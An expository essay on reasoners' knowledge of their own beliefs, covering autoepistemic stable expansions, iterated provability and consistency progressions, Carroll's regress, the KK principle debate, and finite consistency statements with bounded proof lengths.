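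Premises can have several stable expansions or none, as *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) notes. The single premise Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p", has two. In one, the agent does not believe p, and in the other it believes p only because it has assumed Bp. The visitor to Smullyan's island who accepts k ↔ ¬Bk has no stable expansion, and so cannot settle on a set of beliefs even with perfect introspection. Suppose E were a stable expansion. If k is not in E, then ¬Bk is, and k follows. If k is in E, then Bk is too, and ¬k follows, with nothing to support k.

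In 1992, Kurt Konolige removed the self-supporting expansions by letting the agent make assumptions only about what it does not believe. Everything else it believes has to follow from its premises and these negative assumptions. With the premise Bp → p, only the expansion without p remains. No ordinary rule of inference could replace the negative assumptions, because a rule for inferring ¬Bc would have to take account of everything else the agent could derive, including whatever follows from ¬Bc itself. So the agent assumes ¬Bc, draws all the consequences, and checks at the end that c is not among them.

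Konolige also shows that an agent can reach a new belief about the world by trusting a belief it has only inferred it must have. In his example, an agent believes that its copier is broken, and that the copier would be fine unless the agent believed the repairman had arrived. The agent can derive that it believes he has arrived, but not that he has, so its premises have no stable expansion. Adding the premise "if I believe he has arrived, he has" gives an expansion in which he has arrived. Konolige therefore treats such trust as a premise about how particular beliefs relate to the world, not as a law of introspection, and takes KD45, which lacks it, as the logic of the ideal introspective agent.

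This ideal does not include a procedure for reaching it. Moore (1984), in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, remarks on the "nonconstructive character" of the logic, which made it hard to prove even that suitable sets of beliefs exist, and supplies a semantics that allows finite models. For a finite list of propositional premises, one can find the expansions by trying each assignment of true or false to the sentences of the form Bφ in the premises and checking whether it holds up. With n such sentences, there are 2ⁿ assignments.

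With the axioms of Peano Arithmetic as premises, trial and error no longer works. If these axioms are consistent, they have exactly one stable expansion, which contains all their theorems and ¬Bφ for every other sentence of arithmetic. It therefore contains ¬B⊥, the agent's belief in its own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because B cannot be defined in arithmetic and the diagonal lemma gives no sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not believed. But no program can list the whole expansion, since it would then also list the sentences that Peano Arithmetic does not prove, which is impossible. The agent's beliefs about what it believes are all correct, but no reasoner that derives its beliefs from axioms can reach them all. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics* avoids the problem by giving the agent only finitely many beliefs at each moment, so that it can look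 through them and find that φ is missing.

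## Beliefs about beliefs without end

A reasoner that obeys D1 and believes φ also believes □φ. D1 applies to □φ too, so the reasoner believes □□φ, and so on forever. Beliefs about consistency are harder to extend. A reasoner that accepts as an axiom that T cannot prove a contradiction needs a second axiom for "T cannot prove that T can prove a contradiction", and a third for the next statement in the sequence.

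### One proof is enough for all the boxes

Let □ⁿφ be φ with n boxes in front. If Peano Arithmetic proves φ, then n uses of D1 give it □ⁿφ, though each proof is longer than the one before. This yields infinitely many separate theorems. Peano Arithmetic can also prove one statement that covers them all. Getting from n to the code of □ⁿφ is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the function f that does it, and the proof is an induction on n:

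1. Prov(f(0)). This is □φ, which follows from φ by D1.
2. For every x, if x codes a provable sentence, then the sentence "x codes a provable sentence" is itself provable. This is D3 in a general form.
3. For every n, if Prov(f(n)), then Prov(f(n + 1)). This is line 2 with f(n) in place of x.
4. For every n, Prov(f(n)). From lines 1 and 3 by induction.

Line 2 has to be general because the separate instances of D3 would let the reasoner prove the claim for any particular number of boxes, but not the single statement "for every n". Peano Arithmetic can prove the general form because the argument for D1 (take the proof, write out the check) works the same way for every sentence.

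With Artemov's selector proofs, a reasoner could believe that it can prove every C(x) without believing that every C(x) is true. That gap does not arise here, because the sentence with n + 1 boxes means that the sentence with n boxes is provable. Line 4 therefore already means that every member of the sequence after φ is true, so an unbounded reasoner gets the whole sequence from a proof of φ without adding an axiom.

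### A new axiom at every step

Substituting ⊥ for φ and negating gives the sequence ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on. The first member is the consistency statement, and the second means that T cannot prove its own inconsistency. By D3, □⊥ implies □□⊥, so the second member implies the first. In the same way, each later member implies the one before it.

The converse fails. For the theory U, which wrongly believes itself inconsistent, ¬□_U⊥ is true and ¬□_U□_U⊥ is false.

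Nor does the reasoner S, which is T with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom, get the second member from the first. Assume that T proves only truths, and suppose that S did prove ¬□□⊥:

1. T would prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, since S differs from T only in that axiom.
2. T would prove □□⊥ → □⊥, the contrapositive.
3. This is the soundness principle for the sentence □⊥, so by Löb's theorem T would prove □⊥.
4. But □⊥ is false, and T proves only truths.

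The same four lines with more boxes show that no member of the sequence yields the next. Each step needs a new axiom.

The second member, ¬□□⊥, expresses the consistency of S, because S is inconsistent exactly when T refutes its extra axiom, that is, when T proves □⊥. Let T₀ be T, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus Con(Tₙ). As *Well-orders in the transfinite Japaridze algebra II* (2012) notes, Tₙ is provably equivalent to T plus the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so each added consistency statement moves one step along the sequence.

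### Past all the finite steps

Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. It proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ for each n, but given the ordinary list of its axioms, it does not prove the single statement "for every n, ¬□ⁿ⊥", because that is equivalent to its own consistency. We can add Con(T_ω) to get T_ω₊₁, and continue through the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, ω² and far larger ones. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked whether such a series is complete, meaning that every problem has a solution at some stage.

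A problem arises at ω + 1. As Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic only once we have chosen a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and many different programs list them. The same holds at every later limit. We therefore attach theories to notations for ordinals, where the notation for a limit is a program that outputs notations for the stages below it. Two notations for the same ordinal can give theories with different theorems.

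Turing found that the stages up to ω + 1 are enough to prove any true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved by 1939, has this form. Each number encodes positive whole numbers x, y, z and an exponent n above 2, and it passes if xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof. Let θ be the sentence we want to prove. Given n, a program e runs the check on every number up to n. If they all pass, e outputs the notation for n. If one fails, e outputs the notation for the stage just after the limit of e's own outputs. A program can refer to its own code, much as a sentence can refer to itself by the diagonal lemma. Let L be the theory at the limit of e's outputs, and let L⁺ be L with the axiom Con(L) added.

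1. Suppose θ is false. Then from some n onwards, e outputs the notation for L⁺.
2. L contains every theory on e's list, so it contains L⁺ and proves Con(L).
3. By Gödel's theorem, L is inconsistent.
4. So if L is consistent, θ is true. T can carry out this whole argument.
5. L⁺ has Con(L) as an axiom, so L⁺ proves θ.

If θ is true, e outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, so L is a version of T_ω and L⁺ is a version of T_ω₊₁.

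Nobody has settled an open problem this way, because to trust L⁺ one has to know that e's outputs climb through the finite numbers forever, which is to know θ. Anyone who is wrong about this has adopted an inconsistent theory. The consistency statements for the finite stages are not needed either. One could get the same effect without a progression by describing the axioms of Peano Arithmetic as "the usual ones, and also 0 = 1 if some number fails the check". If θ is true, this describes the usual axioms, and their consistency under this description implies θ.

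Turing recognised this and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." Gödel's theorem shows that no mechanical system proves every arithmetical truth, so some steps must rest on what Turing called intuition, a spontaneous judgement that does not come from conscious reasoning. Turing hoped that, with a progression, a mathematician would need intuition only to recognise that a notation stands for an ordinal, and the rest would be mechanical. He wanted this step to require as little intuition as possible, but the notations from the completeness proof leave all the work to intuition.

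Turing proved that the theories can keep getting stronger at every step only if they depend on the notation for the ordinals, not just on the ordinals themselves. This dependence also spoils his idea of ranking theorems by "depth", the smallest ordinal at which they become provable. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) points out that, with some odd notation for ω + 1, the theory at that ordinal already proves the consistency of theories at much larger ordinals.

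Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that adding the soundness principle □φ → φ for every φ at each stage does not prove every truth of arithmetic, refuting a conjecture of Turing's. One might hope to prove more this way than with consistency statements, which all have the form "every number passes this check". But let T* be T plus every true sentence of that form, and take any instance of □φ → φ for a stage whose theorems T* already proves. If that stage does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is one of the truths in T*. If it does prove φ, then T* proves φ too. Either way T* proves the instance, so no stage proves anything that T* does not. And T* does not prove some truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...".

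Feferman then strengthened the principle to "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", known as uniform reflection. This allows the step from "I can prove every case" to "every case holds", which Artemov's reasoner could not take. With uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler proof and sharper bounds. If one allows any computable ordering in place of the traditional notations, then ω + 1 is enough for every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...". The information comes from the choice of ordering. For each sentence of arithmetic, the proof constructs an ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when the sentence is true. Only orderings without infinite descent represent ordinals, so recognising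 that the constructed ordering represents an ordinal is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

According to Pakhomov and colleagues, the number of steps does reflect how strong a theory is for the notations that mathematicians use in practice. But nobody has a general definition of a "natural" notation, so an agent can safely climb the progression only as far as it can tell, by some other means, that its notations are sound. This is trivial for the finite stages, where the agent has to accept one new axiom per step, on the same grounds it has for trusting its existing axioms.

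### Checking before acting

Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot the rule "never use a belief until you have confirmed that you hold it". The robot believes φ, that it has reached the right house. Before handing over the parcel, it must confirm □φ, that it believes φ. But acting on that confirmation means using the belief □φ, so it must first confirm □□φ, and so on.

Every confirmation it needs is available, as the induction above showed for an unbounded reasoner. The robot still never hands over the parcel, because each confirmation has to wait for another. The general theorem that all the confirmations exist doesn't help, since that is one more belief and needs confirming before use. Unlimited time and memory would not help either, so the fault is in the rule. (An agent can also delay forever by always leaving the task to its future self, which is the procrastination paradox.)

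One remedy is to fix the depth in advance, for example by letting the robot confirm □φ and then act. Ordinary computers have this structure. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) gives the example of a BASIC program. An interpreter written in machine language runs the program, an emulator written in microcode may run the interpreter, and the hardware runs the microcode without needing another program to run it. A fixed depth is predictable, but the agent has to run every level whether it needs it or not, and each level of interpretation typically slows a program down by a factor of ten or more. The top check also goes unchecked, and if another level is added to check it, that new level is unchecked instead.

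A program in Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-Lisp can inspect its own execution on demand. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith's 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, presents the language. As far as the user can tell, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, a second copy of the interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. Each level has its own state. A program can contain "reflective" procedures, which run one level up, alongside the interpreter. Such a procedure receives the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of the variables, and a record of what remains to be done, and it can examine or change any of these. For example, a user can write a procedure called QUIT that discards the record of what remains to be done. Calling it from level 1 ends that level, and the prompt for level 2 appears.

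No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but none needs to because, as des Rivières observes, all but finitely many of the levels are "boring", meaning that the interpreter there only ever processes the interpreter's own code. A program's degree of introspection is the number of the highest level that isn't boring. Ordinary programs have degree 1, and a program that runs its own code one level up has degree 2. The real machine starts by running the user's program directly. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the machine creates the state that the next interpreter up would be in if it had been running all along, and continues from there. When that level becomes boring again, the machine drops back down. A program that keeps moving to higher levels will never finish, just like a procedure that keeps calling itself, but the machine can provide every level that a program with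 a finite degree of introspection uses.

This is close to how D1 works for a reasoner. The reasoner need not store □φ, □□φ and the rest, since it can produce any of them from the proof of φ when a question about it arises. In both cases the higher levels are predictable, so they need not be produced until they are needed. 3-Lisp can reconstruct level 2 because the exact program that runs there is known.

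This kind of inspection also has limits. The 3-Lisp interpreter makes variables and the order of events visible, but no level of the tower shows how errors are handled or how the machine stores data. A program can examine its interpreter to find out what the interpreter is doing, but this doesn't establish that the interpreter is right.

Underneath the tower there is still a machine that simply runs. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a logician, had given the reason why something like this is unavoidable in 1895. The dialogue by Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts from a small piece of Euclid:

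- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each as long as some third line.
- Z: Those two sides are equally long.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force the conclusion by logic. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C in a notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and the Tortoise grants that too. Some months later Achilles is still writing, and the list of premises has passed a thousand.

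The Tortoise has plenty of beliefs about what follows from what, but never draws a conclusion. In Smullyan's terms, a type 1 reasoner's beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and a type 2 reasoner also believes that its beliefs are closed in this way. The Tortoise has something like that belief but doesn't apply the rule, and adding more beliefs will not make it do so. At some point a reasoner has to go from A and B to Z without first having "this step is allowed" as a premise. Likewise, the delivery robot must be allowed to use φ because it has φ.

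Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, takes Carroll to have shown that rules cannot all be premises, but adds that we can learn very little from the dialogue about which rules there must be. It is compatible with modus ponens being the only one. It also doesn't rule out bad rules, since a robot that goes straight from "the house has a red door" to "this is the right house" avoids the regress just as well as one that reasons properly.

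A sceptic can distinguish two ways of accepting a rule, as a guide to action or merely as a truth, and ask what could move someone from the second to the first. Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, finds this distinction unsatisfactory and proposes that a rule is a representation of behaviour, which people use for various theoretical and practical purposes. On that view, the behaviour can start before anyone accepts the rule. This fits machines well, because the designer writes down modus ponens to describe what the reasoner does, and the reasoner does it whether or not it has the description.

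Fixed depth and inspection on demand both rely on Carroll's lesson, since the hardware under BASIC and the machine under 3-Lisp follow their rules without first reasoning about them. The two approaches differ in how much of the agent can be inspected and when the agent does the work of inspection. For an agent that seldom needs to examine itself, inspection on demand clearly takes less work, provided something reliably triggers it when it is needed.

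### Does whoever knows know that they know?

An agent can avoid the regress by acting on what it knows without first confirming that it knows it. One of the main disputes in recent epistemology is whether the agent could confirm this if it tried. The KK principle is that whoever knows p knows that they know p.

In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka argued for the principle using a demanding notion of knowledge. Someone who knows p in this sense has grounds good enough to end the inquiry, so that nothing else that may be true, for all they know, would force them to give up the claim. Suppose that Zoe knows p but does not know that she knows it. Then, for all she knows, "Zoe does not know p" is true. By Hintikka's condition, the truth of that sentence would not force her to give up her claim to know p. But it plainly would force her to give it up. So if she knows p, she knows that she knows it.

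The argument is valid, but it relies on the strong sense of "know". Someone who counts a reliable but fallible glance at a clock as knowledge has little reason to be persuaded by it.

Hintikka listed Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza among those who had held the principle that whoever knows p knows that they know it. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, defend a weaker version, that whoever knows p is *in a position to* know that they know it. The original version implies that anyone who knows p already has a belief about their knowledge, a belief about that belief, and so on, which is hard to accept about people. Part of the weaker version's appeal is that denying it would allow odd statements. Someone who says that it is raining, but refuses to take a stance on whether they know this, seems to undermine themselves.

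The best-known objection comes from Timothy Williamson and concerns a Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of trees by eye. Das and Salow give a version with simple numbers. When Magoo judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Suppose he is looking at a 100-inch tree. If he believed that it was at least 98 inches tall, he would be right, but he could easily have believed the same of a 95-inch tree and been wrong. A belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge, so the most he can know is that the tree is at least 95 inches tall.

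Magoo knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, but he is in no position to know that he knows this. He could easily have been looking at a 98-inch tree and believed the same things. The most he could have known then is that the tree was at least 93 inches tall, so his belief "I know that it is at least 95 inches tall" would have been false. That belief is therefore too risky to be knowledge even when it is true.

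The most Magoo knows that he knows is that the tree is at least 90 inches tall, because he would know that much about any tree of 95 inches or more. Each further "knows that" lowers this bound by another 5 inches. At the twentieth level, he knows only that the tree is at least 0 inches tall. So if Williamson is right, Magoo's knowledge about the tree runs out after finitely many levels, while a reasoner that has proved φ can go on adding boxes forever. A proof can be checked symbol by symbol, with no margin of error like Magoo's 5 inches.

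Williamson also puts the objection as a contradiction. Suppose Magoo knows his own limits, so he knows that if he knows a tree is at least x inches tall, it is at least x + 5 inches tall. He knows that this tree is at least 95 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this, so he can deduce that the tree is at least 100 inches tall. He now knows that too, so by KK he can deduce that it is at least 105 inches tall, which is false. At least one of these assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects KK.

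Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, replies that a margin for error applies only to what Magoo learns from one inexact look. He learned that the tree is at least 95 inches tall by looking, but he deduced that it is at least 100, so the margin does not apply to the second bound and the second round never starts. This blocks the contradiction, but the first round still works, and its result is strange. Magoo can see only that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, yet by reasoning about his eyesight he has deduced a bound that exactly matches its height.

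Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco attack the objection at an earlier step, by comparing a knower to a measuring instrument. On this account, Magoo knows p if conditions are normal and p is true in every normal case in which the tree looks to him as it does now. KK follows. If Magoo knows p, he also knows p in every other normal case in which the tree looks the same, because p is true in all the normal cases with that look. "Magoo knows p" is therefore true in all of these cases, so he knows that he knows p.

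In the tree example, the margin therefore depends on how tall the tree looks, not on how tall it is. Suppose a tree that looks 100 inches tall is, in normal conditions, between 95 and 105. Then Magoo knows that it is at least 95 whether it is really 100 inches tall or 98. The drawback is that if the tree is exactly 95 inches tall and looks 100, Magoo still knows that it is at least 95, although a slightly shorter tree in slightly abnormal conditions would have fooled him. Williamson's supporters will deny that this is knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether knowledge needs room for error within normal conditions, or only needs conditions to be normal.

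Das and Salow accept that knowledge must be safe from error and argue that Magoo's second-order belief is safe. They start from the idea that people usually find out what they know by looking at the world rather than at themselves. Someone who wonders whether to take an address book on holiday runs through their friends' addresses, finds they can supply each one, and concludes that they know where everyone lives. This person's rule is "if p, believe that you know p". Someone *follows* the rule if they start from a p that they know, and *tries to follow* it if they start from a p that they only believe. Following the rule always produces a true belief, just as □φ is always true when a reasoner gets it from φ by D1.

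A belief is unsafe only if one could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Magoo follows the rule with the 100-inch tree but only tries to follow it with the 98-inch tree, since he doesn't know that the shorter tree is at least 95 inches tall. If the basis of his belief about the 100-inch tree is following the rule, then the mistake he would have made with the 98-inch tree has a different basis and doesn't make that belief unsafe.

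That may look like a trick, because it builds success into the basis. Das and Salow answer that ordinary deduction needs the same treatment. Suppose someone sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep nearly escaped. If it had, someone else would have falsely told them that a sheep was in the field, and they would have made the same inference. They surely know that there is a sheep or a cow, but their belief would be unsafe if its basis were merely trying to follow the rule of inference.

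An opponent can get round this example by describing the basis more finely, for instance as "inference from something one has seen". This protects the belief about the sheep, since in the other case the person relies on what someone told them, but it doesn't protect Magoo's belief, since he relies on his eyes both times. Das and Salow reject the finer description because it explains badly why the inferred belief is true. On their view, it matters that the person knew the premise, not whether they saw it or heard it. This view of explanation is reasonable, but their defence now depends mostly on it, and someone who is sure that Magoo fails to know that he knows has more reason to doubt the view than to change their mind about Magoo.

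KK also faces an objection that doesn't depend on margins. Goodman and Salow (2017) discuss a case in *Taking a chance on KK* where someone will flip up to 1,000 fair coins in order, stopping at the first heads. Unless we know almost nothing about the future, we can know that the last coin won't be flipped. So there is a first coin that we know won't be flipped, say the 31st. We don't know that the 30th won't be flipped, but we do know that it won't land tails, because then the 31st would be flipped.

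It is unsettling to know that a fair coin won't land tails when, for all you know, it will be flipped. It would be less unsettling if nobody could know this in advance about a fair coin that will in fact be flipped. But this principle conflicts with KK. You know that the 30th coin won't land tails, so by KK you can know that you know it. Together with the principle, this lets you deduce that the 30th coin won't be flipped, which contradicts the assumption that you don't know this.

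A defender of KK has to drop the principle. Goodman and Salow show that the defender can keep a weaker one, that if you *know* a fair coin is about to be flipped, you do not know that it won't land tails. This position is consistent and avoids scepticism, but it allows someone in another room to know that a coin won't land tails while the coin is in the air and has an even chance of landing tails. Those who think that a real chance of error rules out knowledge, even if the knower is unaware of it, will find it easier to give up KK.

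## Reasoners with a limit on the length of proofs

A reasoner that has proved φ can go on to prove □φ, □□φ and so on only because its proofs can be of any length. If its proofs are limited to a million symbols, its beliefs about its own beliefs can run out, as Mr Magoo's knowledge did, because each new level may need a longer proof. But a limit on length also makes one kind of self-knowledge easier. A consistent reasoner that satisfies D1 to D3 can never prove that it has no proof of a contradiction, but it can prove that it has none of a million symbols or fewer.

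### The cost of noticing a proof

The sentence □_k φ means that the reasoner has a proof of φ at most k symbols long. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) measures proofs in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof may contain a line too long for any computer to store. Numbers appear in binary, so writing k takes about log k digits, and a proof may introduce abbreviations for long expressions.

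Each derivability condition now has a price. For D2 the price is small, since joining two proofs by modus ponens adds only a constant number of symbols c:

□_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_(a+b+c) ψ).

D1 and D3 cost more, because the reasoner has to write out a check of the proof. The reflection cost E(k) is the number of symbols that suffice for this:

- If T has a proof of φ with k symbols, it has a proof of □_k φ with E(k) symbols.
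- T proves □_k φ → □_E(k) □_k φ.

Nobody seems to have worked out E exactly for a realistic system. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) shows that a polynomial in k is enough, even for a very weak arithmetic. Harvey Friedman, who first studied these questions in 1979, assumed k². In *Goedel's Second*, a 2017 message to a mailing list, he thinks E is much closer to k, probably k times something like a logarithm. Critch expects a constant multiple of k for practical theorem provers. If each line of a proof names the earlier lines it uses, checking the proof is mostly comparing strings.

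The difference matters a great deal for introspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner has a limit of 1,000,000 symbols and a 1,000-symbol proof of φ, and that it reaches each new level by checking the proof at the level below.

| What the reasoner proves | Symbols if E(k) = 2k | Symbols if E(k) = k² |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| that it can prove φ | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| the second further level | 4,000 | 10¹², too long |
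| the ninth further level | 512,000 | too long |
| the tenth further level | 1,024,000, too long | too long |

So the first case allows nine further levels of "I can prove that I can prove", and the second allows one. A limit a thousand times larger would add ten levels in the first case and none in the second.

A reasoner could get further by proving D3 once as a general law and applying it at each level, instead of checking ever longer proofs. But the proof of the law also uses up some of the allowed length, and after a few more levels the law only guarantees proofs that are over the limit.

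If E(k) = 2k, a reasoner with a budget of a million symbols can notice any belief whose proof has up to 500,000 symbols, but it may miss beliefs with longer proofs.

### Friedman's finite version of Gödel's theorem

The finite consistency statement for n, ¬□_n ⊥, means that T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. If T is consistent, it can prove this for any particular n by checking every candidate proof. But Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidates grows exponentially with n, which raises the question of how short a proof of ¬□_n ⊥ can be.

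Friedman's theorem gives a lower bound. Let f be the inverse of E, so that k symbols are enough to notice a proof of f(k) symbols. Suppose T has no contradiction of length k, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation within k symbols. The argument assumes that k is large and ignores proofs whose length is negligible compared with k.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a short sentence A, and a short proof in T of A ↔ ¬□_f(k) A. So A means "I have no proof of this sentence with f(k) symbols or fewer".
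2. T has a short proof of "if I have no contradiction of length k, then A". Reasoning in T, suppose that A had a proof of f(k) symbols. Then k symbols would suffice to prove □_f(k) A. But the proof of A, together with step 1, also gives a proof of ¬□_f(k) A that is hardly longer than f(k). The two results contradict each other within k symbols. So if there is no such contradiction, A has no proof of f(k) symbols, and A is true.
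3. A has no proof of f(k) symbols. The same argument shows this from outside, since we assumed that T really has no contradiction of length k.
4. Suppose that T could prove in f(k) symbols that it has no contradiction of length k. Adding the short proof from step 2 would give a proof of A of about the same length, which step 3 rules out.

Step 2 uses reflection under a supposition, as D3 allows, while step 3 needs only the bounded form of D1.

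For k = 1,000,000, the theorem rules out proofs of up to about 500,000 symbols if E(k) = 2k, and up to about 1,000 if E(k) = k². Friedman's original argument used reflection twice, so it gave only the fourth root of k, about 32.

Pudlák (2017) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Gödel's second theorem follows from any lower bound of this kind. If T could prove that it is consistent, it could prove ¬□_n ⊥ by substituting a particular n into that statement. This would take about log n symbols, which is far below the bound for large n.

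### How short the proofs can be

Friedman showed that, for a wide class of theories, a proof of ¬□_n ⊥ needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák raised this lower bound to a constant multiple of n/(log n)² for a proof system with Rosser's C-rule, which lets someone who has proved that an object with some property exists name the object and reason about it.

Friedman asked whether polynomially long proofs exist, and Pudlák showed that they do. His result covers finitely axiomatized theories that can code finite sequences of their objects, and it extends to Peano Arithmetic and the usual set theory. The construction in the 1998 chapter starts, like Artemov's selector proof, by defining truth for formulas of limited complexity, which takes only polynomially many symbols. If every line in every proof of m symbols is true in this sense, the same holds for m + 1. Applying this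 step n times gives a proof in T that no proof of n symbols ends in 0 = 1. This proof is short because it goes through the possible lengths one by one instead of searching through all the possible proofs.

For theories with finitely many axioms and the C-rule, Pudlák reduces the length to a constant multiple of n. He does this partly by rearranging any proof of a contradiction so that its formulas have complexity of only about √n, which makes the truth definition smaller. He also uses a shortcut to reach n without taking every step from 0.

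These bounds leave open whether a reasoner limited to proofs of n symbols can prove that it has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. In the system with the C-rule, the shortest such proof has between a constant multiple of n/(log n)² and a constant multiple of n symbols, and n lies in or near that range. The sentence "I have no proof of this sentence with n symbols or fewer" does not settle the question. Any proof of it needs more than n symbols, but deriving it from a finite consistency statement requires a statement about proofs somewhat longer than n. A designer can avoid the problem by letting the reasoner use proofs of up to some fixed multiple of n symbols to show that it has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer.

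T also proves that such proofs exist for every n. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) shows that a program can write these proofs in polynomial time, and that a weak arithmetic proves that the program succeeds for every n. So, as with Artemov's selector proofs, the reasoner believes that for every n it can prove that it has no contradiction up to n, but it does not believe that it has no contradiction at all.

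Proving that ¬□_n ⊥ has a proof takes far fewer symbols than proving ¬□_n ⊥ itself. T can prove that if it is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, checking all the candidates will prove ¬□_n ⊥. This argument works for every n, so T can prove □¬□_n ⊥ by filling in n, again in about log n symbols, where □ without a subscript means provable with no limit on length. For n = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which has about 3,300 binary digits, the proof that a proof exists takes some thousands of symbols, apart from a fixed part. If the lower bound is √n, the proof itself takes at least 10⁵⁰⁰. A reasoner with any realistic limit on proof length can therefore believe, correctly, that ¬□_n ⊥ has a proof from its axioms, but never be able to write that proof out.

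### Vouching for a reasoner that trusts you

For each n, T can prove that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, and the length of the shortest such proof is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial in n bounds the length of T's shortest proof of the same statement about T + Con(T), the slightly stronger reasoner that also believes T is consistent. T can still prove each of these statements, if it is true, by checking every possible proof of up to n symbols.

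The conjecture remains open. Proving it for all suitable theories would imply that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, which would settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. If the two classes were equal, some sound theory would have proofs of polynomial length for every true finite consistency statement, including those about the theory formed by adding its own consistency as an axiom, contradicting the conjecture.

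One reason to believe the conjecture is that its failure for every theory would have a strong consequence. If every theory T had short proofs that T + Con(T) is safe up to n, these results could be chained together to give T short proofs of the same kind for each finite stage in the sequence T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on from the last section. Pudlák also proves a weaker statement. Given a list of proofs in T, one for each n, that T + Con(T) is safe up to n, T + Con(T) cannot prove that the whole list is correct, although it can prove this for T's proofs of T's own safety. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency, because it proves that T is right about statements of this kind, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

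T sometimes has short proofs that adding an axiom it cannot prove produces no contradiction within a given proof length. Pavel Hrubeš constructed true axioms of this kind using a self-referential sentence like Rosser's. Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example for Peano Arithmetic, called *slow consistency*. Peano Arithmetic's axioms divide into fragments that allow induction for more and more complex formulas. Ordinary consistency implies that every fragment is consistent. Slow consistency is the statement that fragment x is consistent whenever F(x) has a value, where F is a function that grows so fast that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it always has one. Peano Arithmetic does not prove slow consistency, and adding slow consistency as an axiom is still not enough to prove ordinary consistency.

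For each particular n, Peano Arithmetic can prove, using polynomially many symbols, that Peano Arithmetic plus slow consistency has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. The argument has two parts. First, a weak fragment of Peano Arithmetic proves that if F(n) has a value, the strengthened theory has no such contradiction. Second, Peano Arithmetic proves for each particular n that F(n) has a value, using polynomially many symbols. The first part fails with ordinary consistency in place of slow consistency, so the method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture. Slow consistency is also much weaker than ordinary consistency, and has to be iterated through an infinite ordinal, ε₀, to reach it.

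In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (April 2026) tried to characterize more generally which axioms can be added to a theory S so that S has short proofs of the extended theory's finite consistency statements. Suppose S has short proofs of its own finite consistency statements. Monroe shows that S also has short proofs of those for S + φ whenever a certain weak arithmetic proves "if S is consistent, so is S + φ". This arithmetic is too weak to prove that exponentials always exist, so a proof in it yields a polynomial q such that any contradiction of n symbols in S + φ leads to one of at most q(n) symbols in S, which S can rule out with a short proof.

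In the other direction, Monroe shows that if Pudlák's conjecture holds for S, the proofs must be long for every true φ that would let S + φ prove that S is consistent. The simplest such φ is Con(S). In an earlier version of the paper, Monroe proposed an exact test for which φ require long proofs, based on whether a somewhat stronger arithmetic proves that Con(S) implies Con(S + φ). The current version refutes that proposal with Hrubeš's construction.

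Monroe also identifies a standard set of hard cases. A theory is a hard case for S if S has no short proofs that the theory is free of contradictions up to a given length. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a k-state Turing machine can run on a blank tape before halting. If k states are enough for a machine that searches T's proofs for a contradiction, someone who knows BB(k) can settle whether T is consistent, because if the machine has not halted after BB(k) steps, it never will. Monroe proves that some true extension of S is a hard case exactly when, for all sufficiently large k, a weak arithmetic with the true value of BB(k) as an axiom is a hard case. This doesn't establish that there are any hard cases, but if there are, these are among them.

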